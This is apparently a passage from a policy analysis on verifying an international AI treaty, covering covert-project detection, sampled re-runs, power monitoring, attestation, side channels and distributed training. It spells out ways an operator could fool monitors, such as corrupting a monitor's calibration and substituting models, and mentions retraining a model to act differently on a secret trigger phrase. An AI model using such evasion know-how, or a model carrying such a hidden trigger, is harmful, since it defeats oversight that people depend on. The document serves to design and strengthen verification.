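The Manhattan Project and Bletchley Park show that a state can keep a secret from one government but not from another. For a treaty, it matters whether the other members find out, even if the public does not. By that standard, the Manhattan Project leaked badly, while Bletchley Park kept its secret from Germany.

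The Soviet biological weapons program is the closest parallel to a covert AI project. It violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed, and it disguised weapons work as civilian research on vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. The treaty had no inspectors, so the case does not show how long such a program could stay hidden under a treaty with inspectors.

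A simple calculation shows why the number of insiders matters. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of exposing the project in any year, the chance that at least one does so within $t$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^{nt}$$

Suppose that $p$, the chance that any one person exposes the project in a given year, is one in 10,000 (an invented figure). A project with 5,000 people then has a 39% chance of exposure in its first year, and one with 200 people has a 2% chance. For the Soviet program, which had 30,000 people over 16 years, the same rate would give about 48 disclosures, yet Western governments did not learn the program's extent until 1989. The true rate was probably far lower, because people feared punishment, could rarely travel abroad, and often knew only about their own part of the work.

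The calculation is also relevant to a disagreement about small sites. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful to foreign governments for clusters of every size down to 16 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect smaller sites to leave less information of every kind because they employ fewer people. Koopmanschap and Barten's view is more convincing, since a handful of trusted technicians could run a cluster of 100 chips.

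The historical record is also biased, because it contains only secrets that eventually came out. Most of these projects lasted for years, while a state might need to hide an AI training run for only a few months. Even if the secret was certain to leak eventually, the run could finish first.

### Which sources work in a closed state?

Some sources depend much more than others on how open the country is. A closed state controls its press, restricts foreign travel and publishes little about its companies.

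| Source | What foreign investigators need | Value in a closed state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing from the state | As good as elsewhere, but mainly during construction |
| Drones and aircraft | Permission to fly | The state can refuse |
| Records of foreign suppliers and banks | Help from the countries where they operate | Good for imports, useless for domestic purchases |
| Permits, company registers and electricity records | Publication or official cooperation | The state can withhold or falsify them |
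| Job advertisements and scientific papers | Publication | Censors can remove them, though a sudden gap may be a clue |
| Interviews | Access to staff | People may be too frightened to tell the truth |
| Whistleblowers | A safe channel and a way out of the country | Rare, but one could be enough to locate a site |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Nothing from the state | Often the best source, but hard to share without exposing how the agency got it |

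This difference in openness would matter in a treaty between the United States and China. Chinese analysts could read American permits and local newspapers, and could learn from employees who took their suspicions to a journalist or a member of Congress. American analysts would have fewer such sources in China and would have to rely more on satellites and spies. The United States has kept large military projects secret, so a hidden site there might still go undetected. But American negotiators would have good reason to ask for more inspections in China than they would need to offer at home, a demand that China could reasonably refuse.

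## Could an unverified system run inside a declared data center?

A state may be able to break the treaty inside a data center it has declared. Suppose the data center has 10,000 H100s and inspectors count every chip. The operator could still use 500 of them to train a model it never reports. It could also submit a model with a valid proof and then use a different one to answer users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

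Workload verification means checking that declared chips run only the computations that the state declared. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep detailed records of the run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that the fingerprints matched the records.

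Shavit relied on the chips to keep an accurate log. Some newer proposals put the recording equipment outside the chips, where the operator has less control over it. They also cover models that are answering users, which matters more for a rule on deployment.

### Making records that the operator cannot rewrite

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. An operator can give inspectors the hash of a record on the day it makes the record, which cryptographers call a commitment. The operator can then keep the contents secret but can't alter them later without being caught.

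Somebody still has to make sure that the record is true in the first place. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, would do this with network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing along a cable. The system would work as follows:

1. Taps on the cables between servers, and between servers and users, hash all the traffic. Inspectors receive only the hashes.
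2. The operator stores the traffic itself and lists what each part of it was, such as the answer to a particular request.
3. Inspectors choose parts of the traffic at random.
4. The operator loads the original data for those parts into computers in a sealed room with no outside connection.
5. Those computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the work, and release only a result that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as pass or fail.

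Who supplies the computers in the sealed room is a political problem as well as a technical one. The United States might suspect that computers from China would pass every Chinese model, and China might suspect that computers from the United States would steal the models. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order." The working draft tries to avoid the need for it by having each side bring its own computers and repeat the calculation on both. The isolation of the room would stop either machine from sending secrets out. The taps would be too simple to reprogram, which leaves an attacker less to exploit.

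A tap also cannot record a job that stays inside a single server, so inspectors need another way to find out what each server was doing.

### Re-running a random sample

Repeating all the work would need a second data center as large as the original, so inspectors would repeat only a sample. Divide the record into intervals, each covering one hour of work on one server. If inspectors re-run a fraction $s$ of the intervals at random, and $k$ of them contain cheating, the chance of catching at least one is

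$$1-(1-s)^k$$

With 1% of intervals re-run and 300 containing cheating, this is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

| Intervals that contain cheating | Chance of detection if inspectors re-run 1% | If they re-run 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling protects much better against long violations than against short ones. An operator that secretly trained a model on 500 chips, or about 62 servers, would accumulate 300 intervals in less than five hours, so a training run that lasted weeks would have almost no chance of escaping detection. But an operator that ran an unproved model on one server for ten hours would have a 90% chance of escaping.

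These figures hold only if the operator cannot predict the sample. If it knew which 1% the inspectors would choose, it could cheat in the other 99% without being caught. Inspectors therefore have to choose the sample after the operator has handed over its hashes. To prevent either government from steering the choice, each could commit to a secret random number, and the two numbers, once revealed, would together determine the sample.

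The formula also holds only if the records are complete. Inspectors might catch an hour of secret training that the operator recorded as idle time, but they could never sample an hour that left no record. In that case $k$ is zero and so is the chance of detection, however many intervals they re-run.

Finally, the formula assumes that a re-run always exposes cheating. If it exposes cheating with probability $q$, the chance of detection falls to $1-(1-sq)^k$. If $q$ is one half, the 95% in the example becomes 78%. A re-run can also fail to match the original result when nobody has cheated, because AI computations don't always give the same result twice.

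### Why honest re-runs can disagree

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it works from left to right. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add far more numbers, in an order that depends on the type of chip and on how many requests it is handling at once. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

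*DiFR* (2025) presents a way to check an answer without regenerating it. The verifier feeds the text that users received through a reference copy of the model in a single pass. At each token, the verifier measures how far the provider's choice departs from the reference copy's, so one early difference can't throw off the whole comparison. The experiments pooled evidence from batches of one to 10,000 tokens and scored detection at a false-positive rate of 1%. Limiting the influence of extreme values sometimes cut the number of tokens needed more than fivefold.

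A false-positive rate of 1% is too high for a final verdict. According to the working draft on network taps, inspectors would screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling. At one million a day, 10,000 honest workloads would fail. If errors were independent, retesting those workloads on fresh text would leave 100 false alarms, and a third round would leave one. But errors may not be independent, since a server with unusual software could fail every time. Inspectors would therefore have to learn the typical causes of honest mismatches before the treaty took effect, and the two sides would need an agreed procedure for resolving the rest.

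Accepting small differences also gives the operator some freedom to cheat, for example by hiding a message in the choice between words the model rates as almost equally likely. Baker and colleagues outline ways to make a model's calculations repeat exactly, which would remove that freedom, but the operator would have to run its models in a way that allows exact repetition.

### What power draw reveals

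Inspectors can also measure the chips from outside. Training and inference (running a finished model) use electricity differently, and several experiments in 2026 tested whether a monitor could tell them apart when the operator tried to disguise one as the other.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, to look for hidden training. The study collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models and tested 20 families of techniques for disguising training. Software that the operator controls reads these measurements and could falsify them, so the method depends on added hardware protection against tampering.

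Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of one H200, a more recent Nvidia chip. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power use dips briefly when it periodically updates the model's weights (the numbers the model learns), since memory speed limits this step.

Putting a probe on every chip would take a lot of equipment. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) considered a single meter on a building's power supply instead. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Their data came from a simulation.

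| Study | Where the monitor was | Training without disguise | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 98.2% of all work classified correctly, with 3.06% false positives | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | On one chip's power cables | 97% of all work classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule that looks for the dip |
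| Kimpson and colleagues | On a simulated building's supply | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs caught within a day, with 0.1% false alarms per run |

Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguise methods also slowed training by 28–69%. The disguise that worked best in the simulated building would have required 93–267% more computing to train a model equally well, according to tests on small models. A government might accept this, but its secret project would take longer or need more chips, and either would give inspectors more chances to notice it.

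All three methods look for signs of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the power signature of the declared work and flagged everything that differed from it. On one H200 running a very small model, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. It caught all 188 episodes hidden inside ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

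A good result on one chip is still far from a working system, because that false alarm rate would be a problem at a larger scale. If 10,000 chips each had such a monitor and the rate stayed the same, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. This estimate is rough because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours.

The operator could also corrupt the recording of declared work, because it controls the chip while inspectors make the recording. Kimpson used 340 windows of declared work to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 windows of training to them raised the threshold so far that the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. The monitor still detected undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only with that would have concluded that it worked. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the monitor with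 well-disguised training.

None of these experiments tested whether a monitor could detect one model being swapped for another, which is a more basic limitation for a verified-deployment rule. If an operator retrains a proved model without changing its size or design, the new version performs the same sequence of operations on different numbers, so its power signature would probably look almost identical. Power monitoring may therefore be nearly useless for finding a substituted model, even though it is promising for finding hidden training.

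### Limiting the connections between chips

Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run a model to answer users. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection could carry the text of answers, but not the updates that chips exchange during training.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 140 gigabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 19 minutes, while the exchanges in an ordinary training run are seconds apart. This bandwidth limit would not prevent training within the 128 chips, though, or stop them from running an unproved model. Scher and Thiergart also expect better methods of distributed training to make such measures easier to evade.

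### Accounting for every chip-hour

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center could register what its chips do, let inspectors verify the register, and then show that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.

In 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 360,000 are unaccounted for, the equivalent of 500 chips working all month. The $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP run in the earlier example takes 24 million chip-hours, so hiding it in that margin would take more than five years. But 500 chips are plenty for retraining an existing model or running one for many users. A 5% margin might therefore be acceptable in a treaty on large training runs but far too wide in one on deployment.

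An operator could also overstate how much computing its declared work needs. Suppose it declares a job of 1,000 chip-hours that a well-written program could finish in 700. Inspectors who re-ran the declared program would get the right answer and might not notice that 300 chip-hours had gone to something else. Baker and colleagues list two related problems that remain unsolved: how to estimate the best efficiency a job could achieve, and how to detect code or data designed to fool a re-run.

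A power meter can put an upper limit on the total amount of computing, because every operation uses some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, calculated how much an operator could hide from a perfect meter. If spare capacity is not the limit, the greatest number of hidden operations is

$$C_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

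where $C_{\text{declared}}$ is the number of declared operations, $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the most and least energy that each could plausibly use, $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least energy a hidden operation could use, and $\Delta E$ is the uncertainty about energy used for other purposes, such as cooling. Suppose a declared operation could use anywhere from 1 to 1.4 units of energy. The operator runs the declared work at 1 unit, lets inspectors assume 1.4, and spends the difference on secret work. If each secret operation uses 0.8 units, and $\Delta E$ is zero, it can do half as much secret work as declared work.

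In measurements on Nvidia's older A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found a schedule that hid computing equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. Their worst-case limit on hidden computing was 116%, which exceeds 100% because secret work could use a less precise number format that runs faster. With further restrictions, including re-running the declared work under the conditions that inspectors had observed, the limit fell to 5.9%. On 10,000 chips, the schedule would hide the work of at least 4,100 chips, while the lower limit would allow at most 590. A power meter alone therefore provides a weak limit, and most of the improvement depends on what else inspectors are allowed to check.

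### Matching a running model to its proof

Inspectors need to know that the system answering users is the one the checker approved. The simplest identifier is a hash of the model's weights. The approval would also have to include a hash of any software the proof relies on, such as a filter that blocks certain answers.

A matching hash only shows that the approved file exists. The operator could keep that file on a disk for inspectors to examine while running a different one on its chips.

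Secure hardware could connect the file to the computation. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's version works. When the system starts, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. In a process called attestation, a remote inspector can check the signature before trusting the system. If the approved software then hashed the weights as it loaded them and refused any whose hash didn't match the file's, inspectors would know which model was running.

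The technology is already on sale and slows models only slightly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for a model with eight billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. The Blackwell version also encrypts the links between chips in a multi-chip system, so the objection in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that existing versions could not protect work spread over several chips is partly out of date. Protecting a training run across thousands of chips would still be a much larger undertaking. AI companies also have yet to offer attestation to their customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four providers it examined made Nvidia's protection available through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses.

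For a treaty, trust is a bigger obstacle than speed. China would have to trust a signature that traces back to an American company, and the United States would have to trust one from Huawei. A government that extracted a chip's signing key could also forge attestations for any model, just as it could forge replies to location checks.

Inspectors could also test the answers a service gives. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test of whether answers from a service and answers from a trusted copy of the model could come from the same source. An auditor can run it without access to the data center. But an operator that recognized the auditor's questions could send them to the proved model and send other users' questions to a different model. And a government's internal system may have no public service to question. Applying *DiFR*'s test to traffic recorded by taps would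 avoid both problems, because inspectors would choose which real conversations to test after they had taken place.

| Method | What it establishes | How often it is wrong | How an operator could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Two files are identical | Practically never. Two different files have about a 1 in $10^{77}$ chance of sharing a 256-bit hash | Show inspectors one file and run another |
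| Attestation | A genuine chip started with approved software | Rarely by chance, but always if somebody has the signing key | Extract the key |
| Test of outputs | The answers look like the proved model's | Inspectors set the false-alarm rate, often at 1%. Missed cases depend on how much text they test and how different the models are | Change the model in ways that seldom affect its answers |

The last weakness is serious for a rule based on proofs, because an operator could retrain a model to behave differently only when it receives a secret phrase. Inspectors who compared a million ordinary answers might find no difference, and the model would then pass the output test even though the proof no longer applied to it.

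### Data that bypasses the taps

Network taps are useful only if nearly all the data passes through them. Computers can also send signals by unintended routes, such as radio waves, sound, or small variations in their power use, and a government could hide equipment inside a server to exploit these routes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) concludes that inspectors can't close every such route, but could probably limit them to a few kilobits per second with shielding, jamming, sensors and surprise inspections in a guarded building.

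A channel of five kilobits per second would take more than three years to move a model with 70 billion parameters, and it would be far too slow for the data exchanges in ordinary training. But it could carry nearly 300 tokens of text per second, since each token takes about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. If an unverified model were already inside the data center, that would be enough for a small group to use it in secret.

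MIRI would therefore combine these defenses with periodic memory wipes. The operator would erase everything stored on the servers and reload only declared models. An undeclared model would then have to return through the slow channel, unless somebody had hidden a storage device. Inspectors would sometimes need to take servers apart, partly to look for such devices.

### Cost and confidentiality

MIRI estimates that the parts for its defenses would cost less than 1% as much as the chips and equipment they protect. That estimate comes from a three-week survey, and nobody has built the system. The working draft on network taps sets a target for added equipment of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Repeating 1% of the work would take about 1% of the original computing, or about 2% if both governments repeated it separately. Guards, inspectors and storage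 for the recorded traffic would cost extra.

The records could be a security risk because they would include customers' conversations and company secrets, and the operator would have to keep them for as long as inspectors might ask for them. Under the working draft, this information would never leave the data center, even in encrypted form. But inspectors would have equipment inside the building, and the operator would have to be sure that none of it could send anything out.

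Military systems would be the hardest case. A government might agree to have a commercial chatbot's traffic recorded but refuse the same for a model that plans military operations or analyzes intelligence. If the treaty exempted those systems, an operator could label its unverified model as military.

### How ready are these methods?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) examines which AI agreements states could verify, using pessimistic assumptions about the difficulty. It distinguishes computations by how sensitive they are. States can already verify claims about low-sensitivity computations on a limited scale, using the secure hardware in recent Nvidia chips. To verify claims about extremely sensitive ones, they would first have to invest heavily in data center security and verification equipment. A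 frontier model's weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so most of the systems a treaty would cover probably belong in the extremely sensitive category.

Other assessments are similar. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that a state could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers made substantial progress. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated attestation for AI governance as requiring research and development. The field is growing, and in May more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). The power experiments published since then are progress, but those that used an external probe on physical hardware each tested a single chip.

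The working draft gives a more optimistic timeline. Its design uses parts that are already available, and the goal is to install it in weeks or months. That timeline doesn't include the time needed to test the system against a capable attacker or to persuade two rival governments to accept it.

Koopmanschap and Barten think known data centers are nevertheless the easier part of the problem, because the operator can switch off any chips whose activity inspectors can't verify. A power meter can confirm that a chip is off much more reliably than it can show what a running chip is computing. A treaty could at first allow only as many chips to run as inspectors could check, then let states switch on more as the methods improved. Early on, that might leave most of a country's AI chips idle, which governments and companies that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them would be very reluctant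 to accept.

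## What if an unverified system needs little hardware?

Inspectors are most likely to find violations that require thousands of chips. A state could break a rule on deployment with far fewer, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips and that a cluster of only a few chips can run the finished model.

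### How much hardware does a finished model need?

Chips that run a model have to hold its weights in memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB), which is about the size Barnett gives for the top openly published models. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so sixteen of them have 1,280 GB, which leaves 280 GB for the text the model is working on. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. They draw about 16 kilowatts before cooling, as much as 15 American homes. The smallest sites that satellites can reliably find draw about 600 times as much power.

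A state could use even less hardware by storing the model at half a byte per parameter. The model would be somewhat less accurate but would take up only 500 GB, which a single server with eight H100s could hold.

Serving many users takes far more hardware. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or two trillion for this model. If sixteen H100s reach 10% of their top speed (an assumed figure), they produce about 800 tokens per second, enough for 40 people at 20 tokens per second each. A service with a million simultaneous users would need about 400,000 chips. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes them several times faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need.

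A state that wanted to use an unverified model throughout its economy would therefore still need large data centers. But 16 chips could run 40 copies of a model day and night to look for weaknesses in another country's computer networks. Inspectors could enforce the rule much more easily against a public service than against a small government team.

### Weights that anyone can copy

A state that wants an unverified model may not have to train one, because it can download published weights or steal unpublished ones. A 1,000 GB file of weights fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection can transfer it in about 22 hours.

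Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, and Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using them. Their draft treaty lets people keep running existing models because they don't think any is dangerous enough to ban.

A verified-deployment rule would be stricter, because as soon as it took effect it would prohibit the use of unproved models that people all over the world already had. Drafters could exempt models published before a certain date and list their hashes, so that nobody could pass off a retrained version as the original. But the exemption would let people use models that nobody had proved safe, which the treaty is supposed to prevent.

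Verifying that a model has been deleted is also difficult, even when only a few people have it. Barnett points out that training leaves copies on many chips and in saved checkpoints. A developer could extract weights from secure hardware more easily than an outsider could. Even if a state deleted every copy, it might have no way to convince its rivals that it had.

Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing them afterwards is much harder. This reasoning also applies to a treaty about deployment. If states had to declare large training runs in advance, inspectors would at least know which models existed and could start monitoring them before anyone copied them.

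### Where proposals set the threshold

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals by compute threshold. Four are studies of verification methods and set none. The other four, all from 2025, are the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The H100 figures below assume $10^{15}$ operations per second for each chip.

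| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Bans computing speeds above | Licenses or monitors computing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ FLOP | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP, or $10^{23}$ for retraining an existing model | $10^{22}$ FLOP | Not set | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | About 10,000 H100s | About 100 H100s |
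| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ FLOP | $10^{25}$ FLOP | About 100,000 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |

The highest proposed threshold for banning training is a thousand times the lowest, partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues set their threshold slightly below the $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, to leave a margin in case training methods improve.

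They chose the limit of 16 H100s to make forbidden training impractically slow. At 40% utilization, sixteen H100s perform

$$16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 6.4 \times 10^{15}$$

operations per second. They reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about 18 days, $10^{23}$ in six months and $10^{24}$ in about five years. Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days for $10^{22}$ and two years for $10^{24}$, because they assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

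A limit that works against training can be too high for a rule on deployment. Even the draft, the strictest of these proposals, requires registration only for clusters larger than 16 H100s. A state would not have to register a cluster of exactly 16, which can run a trillion-parameter model. The same cluster could also change an existing model quickly. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes $4.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or about 18 hours on 16 H100s.

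### Training spread over many small sites

A state could also try to train a large model on many clusters that each stay below the limit. This used to be impractical because chips that train a model together exchange a lot of data. Newer methods, such as the DiLoCo family of algorithms, let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes and continue.

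They can also compress the changes before sending them. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the changes take up 140 GB. Compressing them 150-fold leaves less than 1 GB, which a 100-megabit connection can send in about 75 seconds.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training across several clusters from training on computers contributed by members of a community. A covert project would probably use state-controlled clusters, but the best-known public runs pooled computers from different contributors. According to Import AI (2024), the INTELLECT-1 run in late 2024 trained a model with 10 billion parameters, ten times the size of earlier models trained this way, on a trillion tokens. Its chips ran at 41.4% of their top speed when spread across the United States, compared with 43% without communication between sites.

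The largest published run as of May 2026 was Covenant-72B, which trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters using $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That is about eight times the computation used for INTELLECT-1, but less than 1% of the estimated total for GPT-5.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to estimate how much further a secret project could go. It gives each site no more than 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit connection, and it allows two years for training. It measures the result as

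$$C_{\text{quality}} = C_{\text{performed}} \times \eta \times \chi$$

where $C_{\text{performed}}$ is the number of operations the chips carry out. The factor $\eta$ accounts for losses from slow communication and from averaging copies that have drifted apart. The factor $\chi$ accounts for the small memory at each site, which forces the project to train a smaller model than would be best for that much computing. $C_{\text{quality}}$ is the amount of computing that would produce an equally good model in one well-equipped data center.

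| Training computing, after communication losses | Sites | Hardware cost | Computing that would produce an equally good model in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
| $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, as for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | $441 million | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |
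| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

The first row is slightly above its target because two sites is the smallest possible number. In the third row, $\eta$ is 0.15 and $\chi$ is 0.32, so only about 5% of the work contributes to the model's quality.

These results come from a simulation. Rahman based its efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times more copies. The finding that a project could pass $10^{24}$ FLOP is fairly secure, since training Covenant-72B took almost half that much compute. The figures for $10^{26}$ FLOP are much less certain. Rahman also assumes that the project has enough good training data, which may not be true at that scale.

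Spreading chips across many sites would often be a poor choice for a state. The project in the third row uses 31,250 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. At 40% utilization in the faster number format, about 750 H100s in one building could perform $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in the same two years. That building would draw about a megawatt and look much like an ordinary office from above. Far fewer chips would also be missing from the accounts. Training across many sites is more useful to a private group hiding from its own government, or to a state that expects inspectors to find any site with hundreds of chips.

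The 750 chips are enough because the project can take two years. Today a developer would seldom train for so long, because a rival who started later with better chips, methods and funding would overtake it. Rahman calculates the longest worthwhile run as

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

where $g_H$, $g_S$ and $g_I$ are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At recent rates, $T$ is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed all three, it would be about two years. By slowing legal progress, a treaty would therefore make small hidden clusters more useful.

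### Closing the gap in the 16-chip rule

The MIRI draft already prohibited networks of small clusters that train a model together. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) acknowledges that the ban would have been hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it belonged to a network.

The original rule also set no limit on memory, only on computing speed. Fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory, so each site could hold a much larger model. MIRI therefore added a memory limit of 1,280 GB. MIRI says this forces an evader to use five times as many sites and nearly doubles the cost. Rahman's full paper, published in May, puts the extra cost at about 50% for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. The limit would not affect the $10^{26}$ run in the table, because each of its sites has 16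 H100s with exactly 1,280 GB of memory.

Rahman rates several counter-measures by how well they would work against private groups and against states.

| Counter-measure | Against private groups | Against a state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Many existing chips cannot report their location |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | It makes evasion more expensive but not impossible |
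| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Some training methods can continue after losing a site |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Insiders in a foreign state are hard to reach |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | They would affect ordinary users, and a state could get around them |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Encrypted training traffic can look like ordinary household use |

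None of the measures rates higher than medium against a state. Rahman argues that they would work better in combination, because more sites mean more purchases, more staff and more chances for somebody to talk. In its April post, MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret, because it expects tens of thousands of sites, each needing visits from technicians. But Rahman's run of $10^{25}$ FLOP uses 34 sites, or about 170 with the memory limit, and a government could probably staff those with people it trusted.

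### How long does a threshold last?

Better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes too high. If the need falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of $k$ is

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln r}$$

The most widely used rate is a factor of three a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho and colleagues (2024). Barnett reports estimates from three to 60. The rate of six is within that range but is only an illustration. Rahman assumes 1.5 under a treaty that restricts research, a guess based on correspondence with the people who wrote the MIRI draft. The last column shows how long it would take for a training run that needs 10,000 H100s today to need only 16, if the run's length stayed the same.

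| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time to fall from 10,000 H100s to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 16 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 5.9 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.6 years |

The range is too wide for a treaty to schedule reductions in its threshold. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such invention could make a threshold obsolete before governments had agreed on a new one. These rates apply only to training. A smaller model that matches a larger one needs less memory to run, but none of the estimates measures how quickly that need is falling.

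Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of verification. Even if a violation requires fewer chips, inspectors can still monitor the declared ones, and a secret chip factory would still be larger than the data centers it supplied. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if training across many sites keeps improving. If the number of chips needed fell by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 10,000 to 16 in about six years, so this warning is plausible even without improvements in multi-site training.

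### Could a treaty cover small systems?

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. Scher and colleagues say their limit might have to fall to 8 H100s, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. That limit would still permit the server that can hold a trillion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter. To exclude that server, a treaty would have to cover equipment found in many university departments and small companies.

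Barnett would reduce the number of small clusters by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent chips in large data centers. Any small cluster that inspectors then found would look more suspicious. This would not work for chips that people already own.

Controlling consumer chips would be harder still. Forty gaming cards with 32 GB each have as much memory as sixteen H100s, although slower connections would make them much less efficient. Rahman's memory limit would not cover them, because it counts only the high-bandwidth memory used in specialized AI chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider such monitoring morally undesirable. They would instead restrict research to prevent dangerous training from becoming possible on these machines.

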